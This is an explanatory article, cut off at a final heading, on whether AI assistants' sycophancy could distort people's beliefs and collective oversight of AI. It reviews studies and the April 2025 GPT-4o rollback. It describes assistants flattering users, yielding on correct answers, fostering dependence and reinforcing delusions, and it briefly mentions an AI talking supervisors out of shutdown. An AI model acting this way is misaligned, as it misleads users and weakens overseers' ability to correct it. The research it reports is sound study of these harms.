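# Distortion of human beliefs and judgment by AI assistants as a path to catastrophe

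## The claim and its premises

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system that answers questions, gives advice or drafts text for a person. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are similar. Some researchers argue that assistants can shift their users' beliefs and judgment in ways that nobody intends and the facts do not justify. They argue that if this happens to enough people, societies may lose some of their ability to make sound decisions together, including decisions about AI, and that handling AI badly raises the risk of catastrophe.

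*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) defines "epistemic risks" as risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. It lists sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, among the harms that AI can do unintentionally. It also suggests that humanity's ability to handle other dangers may depend on how well its institutions withstand such effects. These points don't yet make a path to catastrophe, because the argument from sycophancy to catastrophe takes several steps. A reasonable person could reject any of them, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

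### Assistants and the people who use them

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI counted about 1.2 billion weekly users by December, up from more than 900 million in February. Gemini has over a billion monthly users, according to the latest figure, from Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Many people presumably use both, so the ChatGPT and Gemini figures can't be added together.

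Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. About half (49%) said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% said they use them daily. ChatGPT reaches 44% of adults, Gemini 24% and Microsoft's Copilot 17%, so a few products answer most of the questions. Six in ten adults also read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least one adult in ten reads AI-written answers without using a chatbot.

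What people want from assistants matters as much as how many use them. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages into "asking" (the user wants information or clarification), "doing" (the user wants a piece of work) and "expressing" (the user shares a view or feeling and wants nothing back). Outside work, asking is the largest category. People are more than twice as likely to want something done at work as outside it. The most common uses are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking. In the Pew survey, 42% of adults had used a chatbot to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 13% for news, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Ten percent of American adults is more than twenty million people, though the survey asked only whether they had ever done it, which could mean once.

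Developers train assistants partly on human approval. They start with a model that has learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which can continue a document but has no particular tendency to be helpful. People then compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those picks, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has many variants, some of which use ratings from ordinary users or from another AI. All of them reward whatever the rater approves of. Raters mostly approve of correct and useful answers, but they sometimes approve of an answer because it pleases them, so the training also rewards flattery.

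### The terms

Distortion here means a shift in a person's beliefs or judgment that the evidence or their own values do not support. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with a colleague and asks an assistant whether she was in the right, telling it only her side. The assistant agrees warmly and at length. She becomes more confident that she was right, though she has learned nothing new about the quarrel.

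Changing one's mind after talking to an assistant, or relying on one, is not in itself distortion, then. *Belief offloading* means letting an AI system do some of one's believing, and *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes harmless cases from consequential ones. It also distinguishes assisted offloading, where the system offers reasons and comparisons and the person works through them, from automated offloading, where the person takes less part. Distortion can occur in either kind, and neither always produces it. A person may argue with an assistant for an hour and end up with less well-supported beliefs than before, and may also gain a well-supported belief by accepting a reliable assistant's answer without thinking about it.

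The definition assumes that there is a fact about what the evidence supports. That assumption is mostly safe for arithmetic or the dose of a common medicine. But people can disagree for good reasons about whether to raise a tax, so a claim that an assistant distorted their judgment on that question needs a different basis. For example, the assistant might have made two people with the same evidence certain of opposite conclusions because they started with opposite hunches.

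Collective judgment means the conclusions a group reaches through discussion, voting, expertise and institutions, and its ability to correct them. For example, parents at a school might debate whether to start the day later. One has read about teenagers' sleep, another knows the bus timetable, and somebody disputes the figures. They vote, and a year later they check whether the decision worked. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues define this capacity at the scale of a country. It has a social half, in which citizens form, contest and revise their beliefs without systematic distortion, and a political half, in which institutions register what citizens want, make decisions, and answer for the results.

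In their example of a failure, no individual does anything wrong. An agency invites public comments on a rule and checks that every commenter is a real person. Officials have long taken a well-argued letter as a rough sign that the writer cares and knows something about the issue. Once AI assistants write most of the letters, they are all well argued, so officials misread the public even though every letter is honest.

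Oversight of AI means people checking AI systems and their makers, and correcting, restricting or stopping them. For example, radiologists at a hospital might re-read a sample of the scans that an AI tool has cleared, and switch the tool off if it misses too many tumours. Regulators, courts, journalists, voters and the safety staff of AI companies do similar work on a larger scale.

A threat model describes a harm's source, the steps by which it would come about, and the point at which someone could stop it. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales sets out how several AI harms might combine into a disaster. Bales compares threat modelling to planning at the American space agency NASA, where engineers ask which mission failures are plausible enough to prepare for, without waiting for proof that one will happen. An existential catastrophe is human extinction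 or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. As examples of such a loss, Bales mentions a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopian dictatorship that never ends, both taken from the philosopher Toby Ord. Most wars would not qualify, and neither would a decade of foolish policy.

### The argument

With those terms, the case for treating assistants as a source of catastrophic risk comes down to five premises.

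1. Assistants move users' beliefs or judgment away from what the evidence, or the users' own values, support.
2. These shifts add up across people, and the errors that assistants correct do not outweigh them.
3. The affected judgments include those on which oversight of AI depends.
4. People do not notice and repair the damage in time.
5. Weaker oversight makes an existential catastrophe substantially more likely.

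Few people defend all five premises. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, for example, distinguish the risks they describe from existential ones, and claim only that weakened institutions would leave society less able to coordinate against a catastrophe. The list is therefore a reconstruction, useful mainly for showing which premises divide people who seem to agree.

Premise 1 is about individuals, and it can be true even if the effect is tiny. It also does not require a faulty product. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that helpful systems that follow every policy can cause this kind of harm, and that optimizing for user satisfaction can itself produce it.

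Someone can accept all of this and still reject premise 2. If assistants push one user toward overconfidence and the next toward needless doubt, the errors may cancel out in a vote or a market. Assistants also routinely correct people's mistakes about drug interactions, tenancy law and whether a rumour is true. Yang and colleagues think AI could be an unprecedented means of improving how people form beliefs, though they doubt that this will happen by default. Premise 2 requires a net loss, and cases in which assistants misled people cannot establish one without some account of what those people would otherwise have believed.

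Premise 3, on relevance, could fail if people in general grew worse at judging their own quarrels and business ideas while the few thousand who test models and write AI law judged as well as before. Defenders reply that these specialists also use assistants, and that they answer to a public that uses them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that making a model safe helps only if working institutions decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it.

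Premise 4 is that people will fail to notice and fix the damage from AI assistants as they do with most technologies, or at least will take longer to fix it. One reason given is that the damage is to their judgment, which they would need in order to notice it. In the Pew survey, 28% of US adults said chatbots help how informed they are and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Those answers may well be right, but the woman who went to bed sure about her quarrel would also have said that chatbots help. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) adds another reason by describing a possible future where AI systems produce information faster than people can check it, until humans depend entirely on those systems for expertise in fields they can no longer follow. However, researchers can compare assistants' answers with known facts regardless of what users think of them, and developers can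 withdraw a model in a day.

Premise 5 holds only if advanced AI poses a danger that oversight could prevent. If advanced AI would be safe without oversight, or fatal under any amount of it, the quality of oversight matters little. Between those extremes, it could matter a great deal. Distortion could contribute to a catastrophe without causing it, either as a risk factor, which makes a catastrophe from another source more likely, or as one of many smaller harms that weaken a society until a shock makes it collapse.

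The argument needs all five premises, so modest doubts about each one compound. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together about a one-in-three chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Even if all five are true, it follows only that the risk of catastrophe is substantially higher than it would otherwise be. Still, a one-in-three chance of a substantial increase in the risk of extinction is large. The premises can also be partly true. If people lost some of their judgment and repaired the loss late, the risk could still rise somewhat.

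People who make this argument often make a separate claim that the pathway is underrated, meaning that it gets less attention than it deserves compared with other routes from AI to catastrophe. Bales observes that academics have explored the model built around a power-seeking AI relatively well and have comparatively neglected other paths. Neglect alone does not show that a path is underrated, since people may neglect it because it is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. But the pathway could be underrated even if the absolute risk is small. Suppose distortion accounted for one percent of all catastrophic risk from AI and received a tenth of a percent of the effort, and that effort on it did about as much good as effort elsewhere. It would then be underrated, though still a minor part of the problem. All five premises could also be true without the pathway being underrated, either because it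 already gets enough attention or because extra attention could achieve little.

### What unintended distortion leaves out

The argument concerns unintended distortion, not propaganda. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe robocalls from January 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters to save their vote for November. That distortion was intended, because somebody wanted those voters to stay at home. A harder case is a government that fills the web with articles giving its own view of a border dispute. A developer's model learns from the articles along with everything else, and a student who asks about the border gets the government's view as neutral background. The government's campaign is propaganda, but the assistant's contribution is unintended. It removes the source and gives the same account to everyone who asks, and the developer could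 correct this without finding out who wrote the articles.

Unintended distortion also differs from manipulation by an AI with a goal of its own, such as a system that talks its supervisors out of shutting it down. The two are hard to distinguish when an assistant has learned to tell a lonely user that his friends do not understand him, because such answers earned approval in training. This looks like a strategy for keeping him as a user. It would probably count as manipulation under the definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which covers significant shifts in opinion, especially through unfair or hidden influence, and does not mention a goal on the AI's part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that training on human feedback may inadvertently make models more manipulative. Classifying the case as goal-directed manipulation would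 require evidence that the assistant aims to make the man dependent and would switch methods if this one stopped working, rather than merely repeating what scored well. A single conversation will rarely provide that evidence.

The last problem to distinguish from distortion is simple factual error. An assistant that gives the wrong opening hours for a museum misinforms the visitor but doesn't impair their judgment. The distinction is harder to draw when a man suspects his new tablets are giving him headaches and asks why. Suppose the assistant gives him a plausible but false mechanism. If it would have assured him just as readily that the tablets were harmless had he asked for reassurance, then its answer depended mostly on the view he brought to it and little on the tablets, and this is distortion. If everyone who asks gets the same false mechanism, whatever they suspect, it is an ordinary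 mistake. Millions of people could still make that mistake together, and their errors would not cancel out because they would all be wrong in the same way.

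## Sycophancy: how it arises and what it does to users

An assistant is sycophantic if its answer about the tablets depends on what the man already suspects. Sycophancy is the most direct way premise 1 could be true, but this requires both that assistants behave this way and that people judge worse as a result. There is strong evidence that assistants do behave this way. The evidence that it worsens people's judgment is mixed, and the results depend heavily on what researchers compared the sycophantic assistant with.

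### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy includes agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. One can test for it by changing what the user believes or hopes, keeping the facts fixed, and seeing whether the answer changes. Some change is legitimate, because a user's opinion can be evidence. If a plumber says the leak comes from the boiler, an assistant should consider that more likely. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) credits Atwell and colleagues with a proposal to count only the shift toward the user's view that goes beyond what a rational reasoner would make on the same evidence. This allows the assistant to take the plumber's opinion into account, but someone still has to decide how much weight that opinion deserves.

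Sycophancy takes at least three forms. An assistant can agree with a false claim that anyone could check, such as that Nice is the capital of France. It can validate what the user did. For example, when a user writes "I think I did something wrong," the assistant might reply that they did what was right for them, which contradicts the user's words but tells them what they want to hear. An assistant can also mislead by framing or omission, even if everything it says is true. Someone leaning toward buying a flat might get five good reasons to buy it and none against.

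Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted sycophantic behaviors by whether the answer favors the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or subtly. Forty-four papers cover open agreement with a user's factual or logical errors, 16 cover answers that slant a matter of opinion by framing or omission, and only one covers subtle deference to the user's competence.

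They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these experts, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean that any one expert could stand in for all the others. They gave the highest rating to dropping a correct answer when the user pushes back. They counted favoring the user's position as sycophantic whether the assistant did it openly or subtly. When the behavior concerned the user as a person, they mostly counted it only if it was open. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74 on average, while deferential language, which is subtler, scored 0.21.

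A model's sycophancy ranking can depend on the test used. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual objections, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests how models validate people who ask for advice.

Agreeing with a user who is right does not make an answer less accurate, so it does not meet the definition of sycophancy. It also does not show that the assistant is reliable, since an assistant that agrees with everyone will agree with users who are right.

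Comforting a grieving widow is also fine, as long as the comfort is only sympathy. But suppose she asks whether calling the doctor a day earlier would have saved her husband, and it probably would have. Telling her "Nothing could have been done" is then sycophantic by the definition, though many decent people would say it. The definition identifies the loss of accuracy but leaves open whether kindness sometimes justifies it. The experts seem to have felt this difficulty, because on average they gave near-neutral ratings to subtle behaviors of this kind, such as reassuring through tone or leaving out painful feedback.

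The user's preference settles a pure matter of taste, such as which sofa looks nicer, so deferring to it loses nothing. The same isn't true of interpretation, where the experts gave a score of 1.11 to a model that reflects the user's reading of a subjective matter without presenting any other view.

### How training produces it

Sharma and colleagues gave the standard account of sycophancy in 2023. According to a summary in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), they found that five leading assistants were sycophantic across a range of writing tasks, and that human preference data tended to favor answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. They left open how raters' bias comes to shape the model's behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mathematics of that process in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

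Suppose a user asserts something false, and raters compare an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the error. If they choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the reward model, which is trained on their choices, scores that answer higher. In the usual statistical model of such comparisons, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

In the idealized case, training the assistant on these scores multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer optimizes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The raters' 60-to-40 preference for the agreeable answer therefore multiplies its odds by 1.5^β. With that same preference, a model that originally went along with the false claim 20% of the time does so 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 5.

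In general, training increases agreement with false claims exactly when agreement is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the answers the original model would give. Training therefore has little to amplify in a model that would almost never have agreed. Even if most raters prefer agreement, training may not increase it. At least when optimization is weak, the effect depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement, so a few agreeable answers that they reject overwhelmingly can outweigh many that they mildly prefer.

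Shapira and colleagues measured how often publicly available reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and correcting answers scored higher for the rest. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers per prompt increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less sycophantic on the second. The theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimization, which no developer has, but the experiment suggests that the direction of the effect holds in practice.

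Raters may favor answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

Some sycophancy arises before preference training, although 88.7% of the surveyed experts named that training as the main cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the raw next-word predictor through each later stage of training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a line such as "I think the answer is B". Every raw model shifted toward the suggested option, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger known to be unreliable.

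Giving way in conversation followed a different pattern. When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the raw models mostly kept their answer. The finished models dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones. But in one family of models, the tendency to give way was strongest after the stage in which the model imitates example answers, and preference training reduced it. In another family, it grew at every stage. These were small models answering with a single letter, without reasoning first, so the pattern may not carry over to the assistants most people use. Still, it suggests that better raters would fix only part of the problem.

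### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's thumbs-up button lets users rate responses to their own prompts, and OpenAI found that these ratings can contribute to sycophancy. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million. Users soon found that the new version praised almost any idea they gave it, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports of it supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

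OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first, shorter post gave a simpler explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2025).

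OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because the final check relied heavily on the same kind of user approval that had helped to cause it. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, and they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user data were positive.

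Once the problem was visible, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This is evidence on both sides of premise 4, which concerns whether people notice and repair the damage in time. A developer can undo a bad update for half a billion people within a week, but people noticed this one because it was so crude. A smaller shift in the same direction would probably have passed the same tests and drawn fewer complaints.

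### How sycophantic current models are

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the broadest comparison with human advice. The study tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on 11,587 questions and statements. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Two thousand of the prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly problematic actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

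The Reddit figure does not separate sycophancy from leniency, since a model that was lenient toward everybody would also clear many people whom Reddit condemned. ELEPHANT includes a better test, which presents the same conflict once from each side and counts how often a model clears both parties. Leniency could still explain some of these cases, but a model with a consistent view of who was to blame would not clear both.

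More recent models are still sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, in November. It agreed with users' stated views on contested questions about language research 71.7% of the time by default and 54.8% of the time when instructed to put accuracy first. They also asked it about common misconceptions and had a simulated user repeatedly challenge its answers. Its accuracy under this pressure was 59.6% by default and 81.9% with the instruction, so by default it often gave wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, although OpenAI had trained it to be less so. They also cite Anthropic's figures for real conversations with Claude, which was sycophantic in 9% of conversations without pushback from the user and 18% of those with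 it.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no clear upward trend in sycophancy over time. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and measured what share of the arguments in each reply supported the side the user was leaning toward.

### Quarrels and personal advice

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people chatted for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The sycophantic chatbot in that experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do.

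People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the non-sycophantic one. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those with the non-sycophantic chatbot apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the sycophantic one. People trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to come back to it. In one experiment, the researchers told some readers that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Readers who thought it came from an AI trusted the source less but were swayed just as much.

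Nobody knew who had really been in the wrong in the live conflicts discussed in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). According to the preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts. The result is still evidence of distortion, because they assigned people to the chatbots at random. The two groups had similar quarrels but came away with different views of them, so at least one group must have been wrong on average.

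The comparison chatbot disapproved of what participants had done, so the difference between the groups may have arisen because flattery made one group too sure of themselves or because criticism made the other too contrite. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval. The study also measured intentions immediately after a single conversation, so it cannot show whether anyone failed to apologize a week later.

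Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed both gaps. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with people given the neutral chatbot, those given the sycophantic one became somewhat more inclined to take their problems to the AI and somewhat less inclined to take them to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

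Their judgment seems to have suffered less. The sycophantic group was no more certain of its views than the neutral group, no less intellectually humble, and no more inclined to think itself better than the average person. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, so the two studies can both be right. Still, these results make it more likely that some of the earlier effect came from the disapproving chatbot.

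The social finding may matter more in the long run. Friends are some of the people who tell us when we are being unreasonable, and someone who asks them for advice less often will hear such criticism less often. Three weeks is too short to see whether that happens.

### Political and factual beliefs

Chatbots that researchers have made sycophantic can shift people's political attitudes. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants on four political topics. Participants stated their view on an issue such as gun control, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate them, or one instructed to disagree, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. The validating chatbot left people more extreme and more certain, while the ordinary one had no effect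 on their attitudes, as Conlon and Schwardmann note. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day week with chatbots and found no significant difference in how often people changed their minds, even between an accuracy-first chatbot and a strongly sycophantic one. With about 50 people per chatbot, though, they could easily have missed a small effect.

The worst result for an ordinary assistant comes from an experiment with a number puzzle. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot showed another example. A person who guesses "the numbers go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel confirmed, although the example fits the true rule just as well. Among people who saw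 random examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those whose examples came from GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which to choose. The GPT-5.1 group still grew more confident. The chatbot could mislead people without saying anything false, just by choosing examples that fit their guesses. Even a perfectly rational person would be misled if they took those examples for random ones.

However, everyone in this experiment used a chatbot. People who do the puzzle alone also tend to test only examples that fit their guess, so GPT-5.1 may have failed to correct this tendency but not made it worse. Premise 1 requires assistants to leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been, and a comparison with an ideal source of evidence cannot establish that.

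Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether a sycophantic chatbot distorts people's decisions. They gave about 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, including investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes first. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, and it tended to flatter people on every task. If it distorted decisions as critics fear, people who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart after talking to it than if they had decided straight away. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, of whom 82.3% predicted that this would happen.

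Instead, people who used the chatbot ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap between people who had decided alone. They also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. This is probably because 38% of the chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and people had often not thought of those arguments. Sycophancy still did some harm, since the benefit nearly disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive. Even then, people did no worse on this measure than those who had decided alone.

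This is the best evidence against premise 1, at least for ordinary decisions. It is weaker for quarrels. An assistant can provide tax information that the user lacks, but all its information about the colleague in a quarrel comes from the user, so it has less to contribute that would offset the flattery. The participants also had little pride at stake in a three-minute chat about an investment.

Whether assistants stay sycophantic depends partly on what users reward. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot on personal matters, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-supportive version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain's results are consistent with both findings. Users rated their accuracy-first chatbot as less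 respectful and less satisfying than the default, while the sycophantic versions did no better than the default. If that holds generally, developers would gain little by making assistants more sycophantic than they are now, and would lose some approval by making them less so.

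## Delusions reinforced in long conversations

Most of the experiments on sycophancy lasted a few minutes. Some people talk to an assistant for hours a day over several months, and a few of them come to hold beliefs that nobody around them shares. If assistants caused those beliefs, premise 1 is true of at least some users, and the effect on them is far stronger than the experiments found. But researchers have to reconstruct these cases from transcripts and medical records, so it is hard to tell how common such cases are and how much the assistant contributed.

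### What a delusional spiral is

In a delusional spiral, a user grows more confident in a false belief as an assistant repeatedly confirms it over a conversation. The user voices a suspicion, the assistant supports it, and the user comes back with a stronger version. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) recounts the case of an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. He had no history of mental illness. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and had to unplug his mind to escape it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, but he survived.

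Psychosis is a clinical condition in which delusions occur together with hallucinations, disorganized thought and speech, and difficulty functioning, as Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The American manual of psychiatric diagnoses defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. A spiral is a process, and someone can go through one without being psychotic. For example, a man might become sure that he has overturned modern physics, then drop the idea when a physicist shows him the mistake. Newspapers tend to call all such cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis.

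A spiral also differs from ordinary stubbornness, in which a person's confidence stays the same whatever anyone says. In a spiral, the replies raise the person's confidence, and different replies would have stopped the rise.

Role-play is harder to rule out. A user writing a story about a conscious machine may type the same sentences as a user who believes the machine is conscious. Moore and colleagues used an AI model to label messages and had to revise its instructions many times before it could separate role-play from sincere statements reasonably well. Users' actions outside the chat are better evidence of what they believe, but a transcript shows those actions only if the user mentions them.

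### A model of the spiral

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could produce a spiral even in someone who reasons well. In the model, a user initially thinks there is a 50% chance that vaccines are safe and a 50% chance that they are dangerous. Vaccines are in fact safe. The conversation proceeds in rounds of four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
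2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question, like two headlines from the day's news. Each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her. With probability π it replies sycophantically, which means that it makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
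4. The user updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

The sycophancy rate π is 0 for an impartial chatbot and 1 for one whose every response is chosen to please the user. Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 50–70% for leading models as a rough guide. The chatbot isn't told whether vaccines are safe, and it isn't built to convince the user of anything in particular.

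For each of 11 values of π, they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. The first user they simulated was naive, meaning she assumed the chatbot was impartial. When it was impartial, she almost never became that sure. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and kept rising to about half of conversations at π = 1, where the replies only echo what she says. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of her opinion, also misled her, but less often at the same π. So the harm came partly from the false claims and partly from matching them to what she already thought.

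Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. An example calculated from the parameters above shows why. A fact suggesting danger has probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so hearing one multiplies the naive user's odds on "dangerous" by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. A fact suggesting safety divides them by 1.5. If she starts at 50% and hears 12 more facts suggesting danger than safety, her odds on the false view reach 1.5^12 ≈ 130 to 1, or just over 99%.

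Now suppose that π = 1 but the chatbot can only report true facts, and let p be the user's confidence in the false view. With probability p she voices that view, and the chatbot can support it unless both facts point to the truth. The chance that it can is 1 − (3/5)² = 16/25. With probability 1 − p she voices the true view, and the chatbot supports the false one only if both facts happen to point that way, which has probability (2/5)² = 4/25. The overall chance that its reply supports the false view is therefore

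(16p + 4(1 − p))/25 = (4 + 12p)/25.

This is more than half once p exceeds about 0.71. Her belief tends to drift back toward the truth below that point and toward the falsehood above it, even though everything the chatbot tells her is true. Three more messages for the false view than against it take her from 50% to 77%, past that point. If the conversation never ended, about 15% of such users would at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with fewer than 1% of those talking to an impartial chatbot.

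Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π during the conversation. She was much less likely to spiral than the uninformed user, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 she was still more likely to spiral than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values the flattery was so obvious that she discounted it. The chatbot that stuck to true facts misled her more often than the one that made things up, presumably because selective use of facts is harder to detect. The accountant also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but this did not stop his spiral.

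The title's claim about "ideal Bayesians" needs qualifying, because the naive user reasons perfectly but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. The informed user doesn't assume this, which protects her a good deal. A well-calibrated person who is 99% sure of something is wrong about one time in a hundred, so the informed user's chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood cannot exceed about 1%, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. The large effects in the model therefore come from trusting the chatbot too much. Many people probably do, and even a small increase in delusions matters when so many people use chatbots. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as pointing out that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

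The model also leaves out most of what normally keeps people's beliefs in check. The user has no friends or newspapers, and she never loses interest and leaves the chat. By the same arithmetic, if she also heard one impartial fact from somebody else after each reply from the fully sycophantic but factual chatbot, and trusted it equally, the tipping point would rise from 71% to about 92%. If she heard two, there would be no tipping point, and her belief would tend back toward the truth however sure she had become. In this model, then, a spiral needs isolation as well as flattery. The accountant had cut himself off from his family, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot made people slightly less inclined to take their problems to friends and relatives.

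### How often it happens

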